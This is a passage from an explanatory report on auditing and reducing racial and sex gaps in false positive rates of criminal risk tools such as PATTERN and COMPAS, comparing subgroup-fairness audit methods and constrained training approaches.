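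The same forecasts had a gap of 13 points at that cut-off but under 2 points at the contest's own cut-off of 0.5, so scoring at 0.5 concealed a much larger gap. Some of the 13 points may come from pooling men and women, because men tend to have higher forecasts and made up about 92% of the Black people and 79% of the white people with no first-year arrest in the data that Mohler and Porter used. Their results do not show how large the gap was within each sex.

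### Replies from the organisers and the winners

The Institute had cautioned in the rules that its measures were not necessarily the best, and said that a contest needs transparent scoring. Afterwards it asked the winners whether the 0.5 cut-off had affected their entries. It later acknowledged, in *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025), that it was a mistake not to have required winners to discuss fairness and bias in their reports. *A Synthesis* also concludes that the differences between the winning scores had no practical importance.

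Several winners agreed with the criticism. Circo and Wheeler, who placed second for women in the first two rounds, capped all their forecasts, as they report in *National Institute of Justice Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (2022). Wheeler estimates in *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions* that capping worsened their Brier scores by only 0.001 to 0.002. Carroll and colleagues also capped their forecasts, and call the resulting appearance of fairness "somewhat artificial."

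Other winners had small gaps without aiming for them. Motoki, Barbasa and Khongnawang were surprised to win the first-year prize for men, because they had not tuned their model to reduce the gap (*Team MattMarifelSora*, 2022). Walthers, who won the women's prize twice as IdleSpeculation, also took no special steps to reduce it and notes that forecasts seldom passed 0.5 (*Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, 2021).

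Circo and Wheeler suggest adding the gap to the Brier score with a chosen weight, such as 0.1, instead of multiplying. The lower weight would matter more than the switch to addition, because the contest's formula in effect gives the gap a weight of about 0.8. With a weight of 0.1, capping that raised the Brier score by 0.0013 would improve the combined score only if it removed a gap of more than 1.3 percentage points.

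They argue that the original formula made the results for women too dependent on chance, but their example misstates the false positive rate. They imagine 10 Black and 10 white women labeled high-risk, and suppose that 8 of the Black women and 6 of the white women are arrested. They call the resulting 20-point difference in predictive value a difference in false positive rates. With the actual numbers of women who had no first-year arrest, the false positive rates would be 2 of 261 for Black women and 4 of 481 for white women, less than 0.1 percentage points apart.

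### Choosing a cut-off that reveals the gap within each sex

The winners also proposed other cut-offs. Carroll and colleagues suggest the overall base rate for each year, about 30%, 26% and 19%. This would label many more people high-risk, but still a smaller share of women than men. Walthers suggests the average outcome of each race and sex group, which would put many people in every group above their cut-off. But if Black people had a higher base rate than white people of the same sex, they would also have a higher cut-off, which could hide part of the racial gap. Using one cut-off for men and another for women, regardless of race, would avoid that problem.

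Circo and Wheeler would base the cut-off on the costs and benefits of closer supervision, or on how many people an agency can supervise closely. Because these costs are hard to estimate, they suggest that future contests average the results over several cut-offs. Publishing the false positive and false negative rates at each cut-off would be more informative for comparing racial gaps among men and among women, because an average could combine a large gap at one cut-off with none at another.

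Even with a better cut-off, the contest had too few women for a precise comparison. If false positive rates were around 20%, the 95% interval for the first-year racial gap would be about plus or minus 6 percentage points for women, compared with about 2 for men.

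## Searching for the subgroups with the largest gaps

The organisers of the forecasting contest chose in advance to compare Black and white people within each sex. Auditors can instead search many combinations of race, sex, age and other attributes for groups with unusual false positive rates. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, one search for racial gaps singled out Black men, and another flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. The results depend heavily on how a method treats small groups. One influential formula gives very little weight to Native American men on PATTERN's violent scale, although two-thirds of those with no violent arrest were labelled high-risk.

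Auditors search because they cannot know beforehand which combination of traits has the largest gap. Separate checks on race and sex can miss a gap between combined groups, and a check on race and sex together can still miss a gap among young men. Chouldechova and G'Sell searched the COMPAS data to compare two scoring rules, while the methods below examine one tool at a time.

### Multiplying a group's gap by its size

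Kearns and colleagues, who described fairness gerrymandering, also proposed a standard to prevent it, called false positive subgroup fairness. Every group must satisfy

(share of the whole population that belongs to the group and did not reoffend) × |group's FPR − overall FPR| ≤ γ

where γ is a limit that the auditor chooses. The table applies this to the 35,136 men scored on PATTERN's violent scale, whose overall false positive rate is about 38%. The last column is the product, or weighted gap.

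| | Men in the group with no violent arrest, as a share of all men | False positive rate | Distance from overall rate | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 32% | 47.5% | 9 points above | 0.030 |
| White men | 27% | 28.9% | 9 points below | 0.025 |
| Native American men | 2.9% | 67.1% | 29 points above | 0.0085 |

With a limit of 0.01, the tool would fail because the weighted gap for Black men is too large, although the gap for Native American men is within the limit. White men have a below-average false positive rate, but their weighted gap is still larger than that of Native American men because the formula ignores the direction of the difference.

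There are two arguments for weighting by group size. First, the weighted gap reflects the total number of mistakes. Multiplying it by 35,136 gives about 1,000 more mistaken labels among Black men than the overall rate would produce, compared with about 300 more among Native American men. The second argument, which Kearns and colleagues give, is statistical. The false positive rate of a very small group depends mostly on chance, so almost any tool would fail a standard that treated all groups alike. With weighting, the amount of data an auditor needs depends on how complicated the groups are, not on how many there are. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, but the required sample grows roughly with the number of attributes.

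Kearns and colleagues also restrict the search to groups defined by fairly simple rules based on protected attributes. Otherwise no imperfect tool could pass the audit, because an auditor could always define a group afterwards as the people the tool had mislabelled.

To search a large set of groups, Kearns and colleagues turn the audit into a prediction problem. The auditor takes everyone who did not reoffend and tries to predict, from protected attributes alone, who had a high-risk label. If a simple rule does this better than guessing, the people it picks out are a group with an unusual false positive rate. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast method is guaranteed to find such a group in every dataset, but ordinary regression often works in practice. An auditor who is looking only at race and sex can list every group.

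Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested whether the problem arises outside invented examples. They trained models to equalise false positive rates for one attribute at a time, then searched for combined groups with large weighted gaps and often found them. The models predicted which communities had high violent crime, who would pass the bar exam, how students would perform and who earned over $50,000. None of the four datasets concerns individual reoffending.

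Like Gursoy and Kakadiaris's test of COMPAS, the formula compares each group with the whole population. Both therefore miss the gap between Black and white women on the violent scale, where Black women's weighted gap from the whole population is less than 0.001.

### The objection that weighting hides harm to small groups

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues argue in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) that weighting gaps by group size lowers the standard for the groups that most need protection. If one group is a tenth the size of another, its error rate can be ten times as far from the average before the tool fails. A group whose share is smaller than the allowed weighted gap can never make the tool fail, because two rates cannot differ by more than 1. If PATTERN had labelled as high-risk all 1,030 Native American men with no violent arrest, their weighted gap would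 be only about 0.018, well below the figure for Black men.

Their second objection is that weighting a group's gap by its share of the data gives a tool's owner a reason not to collect more data on groups for which the tool is less accurate. Suppose a tool is right for 85% of people overall but for only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the data. The group's weighted gap is 0.70 × 0.01, or 0.007. If the owner collects more data on the group, until it makes up 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014), even though the tool has not changed.

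The incentive problem matters less for PATTERN, because the reviewers work from prison records and cannot choose how many Native American men to include. The first objection still applies in full. The statistical argument for weighting does not help here, because with 1,030 men the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 64% to 70%, and chance cannot explain a rate 29 points above average. The weighted gap is useful for finding where most of the excess mistakes are, but an auditor should report the unweighted rate beside it.

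Himmelreich and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard that every group must meet and testing each group against it. If m is the share of people in a group whom the tool labels correctly and n is the size of the group, they calculate

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

An "optimist" assumes that the tool meets the standard until the data show otherwise, and uses the upper end of the range. A "pessimist" assumes the reverse and uses the lower end. Among men with no violent arrest, Native American men were the least likely to be correctly labeled low-risk on PATTERN's violent scale, at 33%. The range around that figure is about 30% to 35%, so the optimist could accept a claim that every group reaches 35%, while the pessimist could accept only 30%. A small group now affects the result as much as a large one.

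This approach tests whether a tool is accurate enough for every group, which doesn't establish that it treats groups equally. A tool with false positive rates of 5% for white men and 30% for Black men would satisfy a minimum of 65%. The optimist's version also allows poor results when data are scarce. If a tool is right for 5 of 10 people in a group, the upper end of the range is 76%, which would meet the same minimum. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage data collection, although in their tests on common benchmark datasets both measures tended to improve as they added data.

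### Comparing a group with similar people outside it

In the Conditional Bias Scan of Boxer and colleagues, the auditor first chooses a protected group, such as Black defendants. To look for false positives, the auditor keeps only people who did not reoffend. For each Black defendant, a statistical model then estimates the chance that a similar non-Black defendant would be labelled high-risk. The model gives extra weight to non-Black defendants whose sex, age, charge and prior offences are typical of Black defendants. Finally, the scan searches for the subgroup of Black defendants whose actual rate of high-risk labels most clearly exceeds the model's estimates.

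A subgroup may include one or more values of each attribute. ProPublica's data as Boxer and colleagues prepared them have two values each for sex, age and charge, and three for prior offences, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 possible subgroups of Black defendants. With more attributes there are soon too many subgroups to check each one, so the search starts from many random subgroups and improves each by changing one attribute at a time.

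The scan scores each subgroup by how much better the data fit a bias than no bias. If everyone in a subgroup of n people has the same expected false positive rate e, and the actual rate r is higher, the score is

n × [r ln(r/e) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − e))]

A group of 100 people with an expected rate of 20% and an actual rate of 40% scores 10.5. A group of 1,000 with the same rates would score 105. If the actual rate were only 30%, the group of 100 would score 2.8. The score therefore increases with group size, as it does for Kearns and colleagues, but halving the gap cuts it to about a quarter. On PATTERN's violent scale, with the overall rate of 38% as the expected rate, Native American men would score about 175 and Black men about 200. These scores are similar, although the two groups' weighted gaps differ by a factor of more than three.

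The top score in any search will look impressive, because it is the highest of many. Boxer and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search many times on shuffled data in which membership of the protected group makes no difference. They call a result significant only if fewer than 5% of these searches produce a score at least as high.

They ran the scan on 6,172 defendants, choosing a different protected group each time. These are some of the results for false positive rates.

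| Protected group | Subgroup found (number who did not reoffend) | False positive rate | Rate in the comparison group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | Charged with felonies (403) | 55% | 29% | 149 |
| Black | Men (1,168) | 44% | 19% | 101 |
| Women | Six or more prior offences (40) | 80% | 65% | 47 |
| White | Women under 25 with no prior offences (31) | 71% | 56% | 2 |

The comparison group consists of people with the same listed characteristics outside the protected group. For Black men, it is all other men.

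A second version of the scan uses predicted risk instead of the high-risk label. Boxer and colleagues converted each COMPAS score into the share of all defendants with that score who reoffended. Among men who did not reoffend, this predicted risk averaged 0.45 for Black men and 0.35 for other men. These averages are easy to mistake for false positive rates, especially since Black men's false positive rate is 44%. The averages differ by 10 points, compared with 25 for the false positive rates. The gap in false positive rates is larger because many men have scores near the cut-off, so a moderate difference in scores produces a large difference in labels.

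The score for Black men would be about 190 if it were calculated from the raw rates alone. The reported score is 101 because the scan adjusts for age, charge and prior offences. These characteristics evidently explain part of the racial gap among men, but the rest is still highly significant.

The result for women with six or more prior offences is less reliable. Among 40 women, raw rates of 80% against 65% would give a score of about 2, but the reported score is 47. The model must have predicted high-risk labels for far fewer of these women than the comparison with men suggests. Boxer and colleagues warn that the method is reliable only if its models fit the data well, and a poor fit is most likely in a group this small.

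The scan also reports only the strongest subgroup. Although it identified Black men, there can still be a gap between Black and white women, and there clearly is one on the violent scale. When Boxer and colleagues searched for differential prediction, where Black defendants reoffend less often than others with similar risk scores, the top subgroup was Black women. But its scan score was only 2.2, and Boxer and colleagues report no significant bias of this kind against Black defendants.

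### Limiting the share of false alarms

Testing many groups produces some apparent gaps by chance, which is why DeMichele and colleagues set such a strict threshold for the PSA. If a tool treated 48 groups identically and an auditor ran an independent test on each at the usual 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false gap would be over 90%.

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès present a way to limit how many groups an auditor is likely to flag wrongly. They examined 6,781 people in ProPublica's data, grouped by race, sex, age and combinations of these. (The paper gives the number of groups as 58 in its introduction and 48 in its results.) They flagged a group only if there was good evidence that its false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the overall rate.

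To measure uncertainty, they repeatedly drew random samples from the data, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated each group's rate to get a p-value for each group. They then ranked the p-values from smallest to largest and applied a threshold that loosens as more groups qualify. With 48 groups and a 10% limit on false flags, flagging one group requires a p-value of at most about 0.002, while flagging 20 requires the twentieth-smallest p-value to be at most about 0.042.

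The guarantee is that, on average over many such audits, no more than 10% of flags are false. It does not mean that each flag has a 90% chance of being right, and it does not limit how many badly treated groups the audit misses. It holds only approximately in finite samples, although in simulations with income data the share of false flags stayed below 5%.

Cherian and Candès chose this guarantee for flags because they consider wrongly flagging a group less serious than wrongly declaring that it is treated acceptably. For those declarations, they use a stricter method that limits the chance of making even one mistake across all the groups.

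Among Black defendants, the audit traced the disparity to younger people. But it also flagged nearly every other group under 25, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how COMPAS treats youth. The scan by Boxer and colleagues supports this interpretation, since its highest score was for defendants under 25 charged with felonies.

These results do not show how much of the racial gap is due to age. The audit compares every group with the overall average, so it could flag both young Black men and young white men even if their rates were 20 points apart. To find the racial gap among young men, an auditor would have to compare those two groups directly. Several flagged groups may also contain many of the same people, since young Black men also belong to the groups "Black", "under 25" and "Black men".

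When Cherian and Candès looked for low predictive value instead, the only groups they flagged were women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Simpler comparisons of men and women on COMPAS also found that high-risk labels were less reliable for women.

### Groups too small to test

Common methods for calculating uncertainty can be unreliable when a group has only a few members, and correcting for multiple tests does not fix this. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two tests of whether the difference between a group's rate of favourable decisions and everyone else's could be due to chance. The approach extends to other measures, including false positive rates.

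An auditor counts the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, a standard test based on the bell curve is accurate enough. Otherwise the auditor uses a Bayesian test, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally probable and updates those probabilities with the data. A computer then draws thousands of pairs of rates according to the updated probabilities and calculates the difference within each pair. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, the auditor treats the gap as significant.

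Of the 31 white women under 25 with no prior offences, about 22 had a high-risk label, compared with 39 of 70 other women in the same age group with no prior offences. The gap is 15 percentage points. Because only 9 of the white women had a low-risk label, the Bayesian test applies, and it gives a range of roughly −5 to 33 points. The range includes zero, so the data are compatible with no gap, even before adjusting for the number of groups the scan searched.

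Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how large a group must be before any gap could count as significant. If 30% of all people have an unfavourable label, a group of 10 needs at least 6 members with one for the gap to be significant. If 50% do, it needs at least 9. If 90% do, a group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them have an unfavourable label. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, calls the range in which no gap could be significant the "no-power zone". It also argues that fixed thresholds cause false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones.

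Significance tests have the opposite weakness in large groups, where they can flag gaps too small to matter. If two groups each contain 10,000 people who did not reoffend and their false positive rates are around 40%, a gap of 1.4 points is significant. Cherian and Candès avoid this by using a 5-point margin. The size-adaptive procedure tests one group at a time, so an auditor who applies it to many groups still needs to correct for multiple tests.

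### Where to stop adding attributes

Kong objects that an auditor must keep splitting groups or stop at an arbitrary point. This is also a practical problem because the number of groups grows quickly, as Himmelreich and colleagues show. Three yes-or-no attributes, three categories of gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2,592 groups, without counting age. An auditor who tested each group at the 5% level would expect to find about 130 significant gaps by chance, even if the tool treated every group equally.

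Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) argue in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* that there is no good moral reason to protect broad groups but ignore their intersections. They add that a designer who required equal error rates in a thousand or more groups might find that no useful tool could meet every requirement, and that each group would need a large sample, which is hard to get.

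Wu and colleagues suggest allowing error rates to differ by a small margin, such as 5 percentage points, instead of requiring equality. They apply the margin to false negative rates, but it works equally well for false positives. It makes the requirements easier to meet but doesn't settle which groups to include. They also admit that a designer may know in advance which group will end up at the unfavourable edge of the margin. They also suggest that agencies define unfairness narrowly for each problem and justify the definition on historical grounds. An agency would then have to explain why it checks some groups and not others, which is more demanding than checking whatever groups the data happen to contain.

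The statistical methods instead limit the search to groups where the data can reveal a gap. This is less arbitrary than choosing a number of attributes, but the limit then depends on record-keeping. An auditor should list groups beyond that limit as untested, not as having passed. Combining several years of data may make it possible to test them.

Searching by race and sex alone is still manageable. PATTERN's five racial groups and two sexes make ten combinations, most of them with over a thousand people. Adding three age bands would make thirty, and some of these would be too small to test, since the review includes only 96 Asian women and 248 Native American women. Comparisons that include age therefore need caution, but that is no reason to skip comparisons by race and sex.

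### Flagging only gaps that base rates do not justify

A search for high false positive rates will also find groups that simply have higher base rates. Boxer and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data. When they raised a subgroup's true and predicted risk by the same amount, so that the predictions remained accurate, their false positive scan still flagged it.

A small difference in risk can produce a large gap in false positive rates. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, by Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), gives an example in which everyone in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending, everyone in another has a 49% chance, and the cut-off is 50%. The risk predictions are perfectly accurate, but the false positive rate is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. They argue that a 2-point difference in risk cannot justify so large a difference in treatment, although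 a difference between 99% and 1% might. A search that ignores any gap that goes with a difference in risk would miss this one.

Their criterion allows a gap only in proportion to the difference in risk:

group's FPR − FPR of everyone else ≤ λ × (group's average risk − average risk of everyone else)

Both averages cover only people who did not reoffend. If the group's average risk is no higher than everyone else's, its false positive rate must not be higher either. The constant λ (lambda) equals the harm the auditor assigns to a false positive plus the harm assigned to a false negative, divided by the harm assigned to unequal error rates. If λ is zero, false positive rates must be equal. If it is very large, almost any difference in risk is enough to allow any gap.

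Menghani and colleagues search for violations with a scan much like the one above, but they set a higher expected false positive rate for people at higher risk. For COMPAS, they estimate each person's risk from recorded characteristics and outcomes rather than from the COMPAS score, because errors caused by bias in the score could otherwise seem justified.

The table applies a rough version of the criterion to the race and sex groups in the federal prison and Broward County data. It compares Black people with white people of the same sex and uses base rates in place of average risk among those who did not reoffend. The last column gives the smallest λ at which the criterion would allow the gap.

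| | Racial gap in false positive rates | Difference in base rates | Smallest λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN general, men | 21.6 points | 6.8 points | 3.2 |
| PATTERN general, women | 1.9 points | −7.6 points | None |
| PATTERN violent, men | 18.6 points | 11.8 points | 1.6 |
| COMPAS violent, men | 17.0 points | 10.0 points | 1.7 |
| COMPAS violent, women | 10.3 points | 5.2 points | 2.0 |

On COMPAS's violent scale, the gap is larger among men in percentage points, but slightly larger among women relative to the difference in base rates. On PATTERN's general scale, the criterion rightly makes no allowance for the small gap among women at any value of λ, because Black women reoffended less often than white women. A scan would probably not flag that gap, though, because it may be due to chance.

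Most of the other cases depend on the choice of λ. If the two kinds of error and unequal error rates are all considered equally bad, λ is 2. The gap among men on PATTERN's general scale would then be unjustified, the gaps among men on both violent scales would be acceptable, and the gap among women on COMPAS would be almost exactly at the limit. Someone who cared more about equal error rates would choose a lower λ and might reject all of these gaps.

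Any bias in the arrest records also biases the criterion. If the records overstate the difference in risk between Black and white men, the criterion allows too much of the gap. An auditor can guard against this by also publishing the unadjusted gap and repeating the calculation with a smaller difference in base rates. For example, if the true difference on PATTERN's violent scale for men were 8 points instead of 11.8, the smallest λ that allowed the 18.6-point gap would rise from 1.6 to 2.3.

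## Training a tool to equalise errors across race and sex

When an audit finds a racial gap in false positive rates, a tool's developers can shrink it by changing the cut-offs, the way they train the tool or the outcome it predicts. But if they equalise the rates by race alone, they may open a new gap among women. The three training methods described here handle race and sex together. Only one has results on reoffending data, and it equalises predicted rates of reoffending rather than false positive rates.

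### What developers can change

Changing the cut-offs is simplest, because the scores stay the same and one group needs a higher score than another for a high-risk label. Wu and colleagues describe a variant that affects only borderline cases, giving the favourable label to people from a disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to everyone else.

Developers can also alter the data before training by removing items that correlate closely with race, giving some records more weight or changing some recorded outcomes. Or they can alter the training by penalising the model for treating groups differently.

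A more basic change is to predict a different outcome, such as new convictions, as proposed for PATTERN. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that officials mainly want to know who will commit a violent crime. Arrests for violence are rare, so developers often train tools on arrests of every kind. A person who is unlikely to hurt anyone may then get a high score because they are likely to be arrested for drug possession.

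### Equalising by race alone

Suppose a tool has the false positive rates in the "before" column below. Its developers raise the cut-off for Black people until the pooled rates for the two races match. (The numbers are invented.)

| People with no new arrest | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 800 | 40% | 21% |
| Black women | 200 | 15% | 6% |
| White men | 600 | 20% | 20% |
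| White women | 400 | 15% | 15% |
| All Black people | 1,000 | 35% | 18% |
| All white people | 1,000 | 18% | 18% |

The gap in false positive rates between Black and white men falls from 20 points to 1. There was originally no gap among women, but Black women now have a false positive rate 9 points lower than white women. The tool also misses more of the Black women who do reoffend.

Much the same could happen with PATTERN's general scales. A higher cut-off for Black people could make the pooled false positive rates equal across race. If it removed the same share of false positives for each sex, the rate would be about 19% for both Black and white men, but 6% for Black women and 11% for white women.

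Equalising false positive rates by race alone can also leave large racial gaps within each sex. If the gaps among men and women are in opposite directions and cancel out, the pooled rates for each race already match, so the developers would change nothing.

Raising the cut-off only for Black men would solve the problem in the table. But the developers would have to know which group to adjust, and to apply a different rule to people because of their race and sex.

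### A learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues, who described fairness gerrymandering, built the search for badly treated groups into training. In their method, two programs, a learner and an auditor, repeatedly exchange results. The learner fits a model that predicts the outcome as accurately as possible. The auditor searches combinations of protected attributes for the group with the largest weighted gap, which is the difference between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the group's share of the population.

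If that gap is over the limit, the learner fits the model again with an extra penalty for false positives in that group. If the group's rate was too low, the penalty works in reverse. The auditor then searches the new model, and the exchange continues.

In the invented example, suppose that half of the people scored have no new arrest. Black men with no new arrest are then 20% of everyone scored, and their false positive rate of 40% is 13.5 points above the overall rate of 26.5%. Their weighted gap is 0.20 × 0.135, or 0.027, which is over a limit of 0.01. If the penalty lowers their rate to 24% and the other groups' rates don't change, the overall rate falls to about 20% and the weighted gap to 0.008. The model then meets the limit, although the rate for Black men is still 4 points above the rate for white men.

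Correcting the model for one group can make another group the worst treated, so repeated corrections may just shift the problem between groups. Kearns and colleagues therefore keep the models from many rounds and pick one at random to label each person. The limit on differences in error rates between groups applies to the average over all the models. Two people with identical records can get different labels by chance, which would be hard to defend in court.

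None of the four datasets in their 2018 experiments covered individual reoffending, so the results do not show how much accuracy a risk tool would lose. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) ran a slower but more thorough search on US Census data and consistently found groups with larger disparities than the auditor in the older method's software did. That software may therefore pass a model that exceeds the software's own limit on disparities.

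### A stricter search for the worst-treated group

Němeček and colleagues use the same fairness measure but train the model with mixed-integer optimisation, a method for problems where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as a label of 0 or 1. Given enough time, it can prove that no better solution exists.

The program searches for the most accurate model. Each time it finds a candidate, a second search finds the group with the largest weighted gap in false positive rates. If that gap is over the limit, the program adds a rule against it and continues. This is practical because rules for a few groups are usually enough to keep the rest within the limit. In one dataset, combinations of 12 attributes defined 56 million possible groups, but the program needed rules for only about 10 of them on average.

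The researchers tested the method on five datasets of 2018 Census survey responses from California, with outcomes such as income and employment. A false positive might be someone the model wrongly predicts has a high income. They set the limit at 0.01 for four datasets. For the fifth they set it at 0.005, because an ordinary model already met the looser limit.

The new models kept almost exactly to the limit on the training data. They sometimes exceeded it on new data, but mostly by less than half. Němeček and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as modest, and in some cases negligible.

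The models in the main tests multiply each fact about a person by a weight and add up the results, much as PATTERN adds up points. The method might therefore suit risk tools, although nobody seems to have tried it on one. But it counts a gap for less when the group is smaller, so it would do as little as the older method for small groups such as Native American men on PATTERN's violent scale.

### A penalty for predictions that differ between groups

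Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, did use reoffending data. They trained their own model on ProPublica's COMPAS data, with sex, age and four ethnic categories as protected attributes. The training minimises

prediction error + weight × dependence of the predictions on the protected attributes

The developer chooses the weight on the dependence term, and with a weight of zero the tool is trained only for accuracy. The term is based on distance covariance, which measures whether people who differ more in sex, ethnicity or age also differ more in predicted risk. It is zero only if the predictions are unrelated to the attributes. In one version, Lee and colleagues combine all the attributes before calculating it, so that it can pick up a pattern specific to Black women. A second version also measures links among the attributes themselves.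 It became unstable at high weights because age and ethnicity are related in these data, and changing the predictions cannot alter that.

| | No penalty | Joined attributes | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.3% | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| Share of variation in predicted risk that lies between groups | 25% | 9% | 10% |

Part of the lost accuracy probably comes from treating age as a protected attribute, since age is a strong predictor of reoffending. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that one might not want to protect age in a risk tool, and included it to show that the method can handle it. A penalty for race and sex alone might reduce accuracy less.

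Training with a penalty that applied only to the difference between white and non-white defendants moved predictions for those two groups closer together, but differences remained between men and women and among the non-white groups.

The method aims to equalise predicted rates of reoffending across groups, which researchers call demographic parity. This does not equalise false positive rates. Suppose a tool labels 40 people high-risk in each of two groups of 100. In the first group, 50 people reoffend, and the tool labels 30 of them high-risk. In the second, 30 reoffend, and it labels 20 of them high-risk. The false positive rate is 10 of the 50 people who do not reoffend, or 20%, in the first group and 20 of 70, or 29%, in the second. In the COMPAS data, Black men have the highest base rate of reoffending, so a strong enough penalty could reverse the racial gap among men instead of closing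 it.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

A common objection to all these methods is that they make a tool less accurate and so put the public at risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute this view to Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, among others, and argue that it overstates the harm.

Their evidence also comes from COMPAS in Broward County. Using 60,789 scores, they estimate that Black people score 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. They say the comparison accounts for criminal history, but their list of variables contains no measure of prior offences, so the estimate may partly reflect differences in criminal records.

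They then trained models on a file of 6,216 people with known outcomes, after correcting the error that Barenstein had found. In one test, they compared an ordinary model with one that labels nearly equal shares of Black people and others high-risk. In another, the constraint was on error rates. The rates below are calculated from their counts for 1,244 people. (They treat a low-risk label as the positive result, so their "false negatives" are false positives here.)

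| | Equal shares: before | Equal shares: after | Error rates: before | Error rates: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black people | 17.5% | 0.6% | 26.7% | 7.5% |
| False positive rate, others | 6.1% | 0.2% | 10.1% | 2.7% |
| False negative rate, Black people | 41% | 95% | 24% | 51% |
| False negative rate, others | 69% | 96% | 50% | 72% |
| People labelled high-risk | 300 | 23 | 431 | 219 |
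| Accuracy | 74.2% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 75.9% |

The equal-shares model removes the gap by labelling almost nobody high-risk, much as teams in the federal forecasting contest did by capping their forecasts.

Constraining error rates works better. The racial gap in false positive rates falls from 17 points to 5, and accuracy falls by only 0.6 points. But the model labels half as many people high-risk, which would shrink the gap anyway, and the ratio between the two false positive rates rises slightly, from 2.6 to 2.8. The model makes 102 fewer false positives but misses 110 more people who reoffend. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and accuracy counts both equally.

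Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that the constrained models miss more people who are later rearrested, but reply that rearrest is a biased measure of crime. They cite figures showing that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs. They argue that a fairness constraint does not reduce public safety if it corrects for no more than the bias in arrests.

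This argument does not justify the equal-shares model. The model misses 143 more Black people who were rearrested, and the argument holds only if almost none of them had committed a crime that mattered. The model also misses 47 more people from other groups, and bias against Black people does not explain why those misses would be harmless.

The argument is more plausible for the constraint on error rates, but it still requires an estimate of how far arrests overstate the difference in crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that the gap they found in COMPAS scores is similar to an 11% racial gap that another study found in pretrial detention. They acknowledge that this similarity is not conclusive. Both gaps could partly reflect differences in criminal records.

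They also argue that even if arrests were unbiased, a developer could often find a model with a smaller disparity without losing accuracy, because many different models can predict an outcome about equally well. For example, Chouldechova and G'Sell's count of prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS but had almost no racial gap among young men.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compared Black people with everyone else and Hispanic people with everyone else, and looked separately at age and marital status, but they did not examine race and sex together. Their results therefore do not show whether narrowing the gap benefited Black women as well as Black men, or opened a new gap among women.

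### Different cut-offs for people with the same risk

Another objection is that separate cut-offs, unlike a single cut-off, treat people with the same likelihood of reoffending differently. Francesca Lagioia, Riccardo Rovatti and Giovanni Sartor argue this in an analysis of COMPAS, which Wu and colleagues summarise. Suppose the cut-off is 40 points for white men and 50 for Black men, and a score of 45 means a 50% chance of reoffending for both. A white man with 45 points is then classed as high-risk and a Black man with 45 points as low-risk. If a score means the same likelihood of reoffending in every group, separate cut-offs also reduce accuracy for at least one group.

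That condition often fails. On PATTERN's general scale, Black men are on average 6.6 points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score. A somewhat higher cut-off for Black men would therefore treat people with the same risk more alike. But it would do little to equalise false positive rates, because this overprediction accounts for only about 4 points of the 21.6-point gap among men. To close the rest, the Bureau would have to label some Black men low-risk and some white men with the same chance of rearrest high-risk.

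Treating equal risk equally would widen the gap on the violent scale. That scale underpredicts violent arrests for Black men, so they would be given a lower cut-off and would have more false positives.

All of this assumes that risk means the chance of a new arrest. If police are more likely to arrest a Black man than a white man for the same conduct, a Black man is less likely to commit a crime than a white man with the same chance of arrest. Wu and colleagues suggest that separate cut-offs may be justified when the data are biased against a group, and a single cut-off when the data represent every group fairly. The disagreements about treating individuals alike and about cost are therefore partly the same, because both depend on how far arrest records can be trusted.

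### Using race to set cut-offs

Separate cut-offs by race face a legal obstacle in the United States, even if the statistical case for them is good. As Wu and colleagues describe the general rule, an institution must first exhaust race-neutral options, and any different treatment by race must be narrowly tailored. They recommend basing any adjustment on the institution's own history. For a risk tool, that might mean evidence that police in the county had arrested Black people too readily, which would be a stronger basis than a general wish for equal error rates.

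Officials have had more freedom to take account of sex than of race, as PATTERN's separate scales for men and women and the *Loomis* decision show. But a separate cut-off for men applies to men of both races, so it could not produce the adjustment for Black men alone in the invented example.

The law may give developers more freedom to use race during training than when the tool scores people. The method of Lee and colleagues needs the protected attributes to calculate the penalty, but the finished model can work without them, although the one in their COMPAS test did use race as an input. Without them, two people with the same record would get the same label whatever their race. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite, argues that using race to decide which other facts a tool should consider is not necessarily unlawful discrimination. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai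 add that a constraint that undoes bias introduced by the model itself should not count as affirmative action. These are arguments about what courts should accept, and a developer could not be sure that a court would agree.

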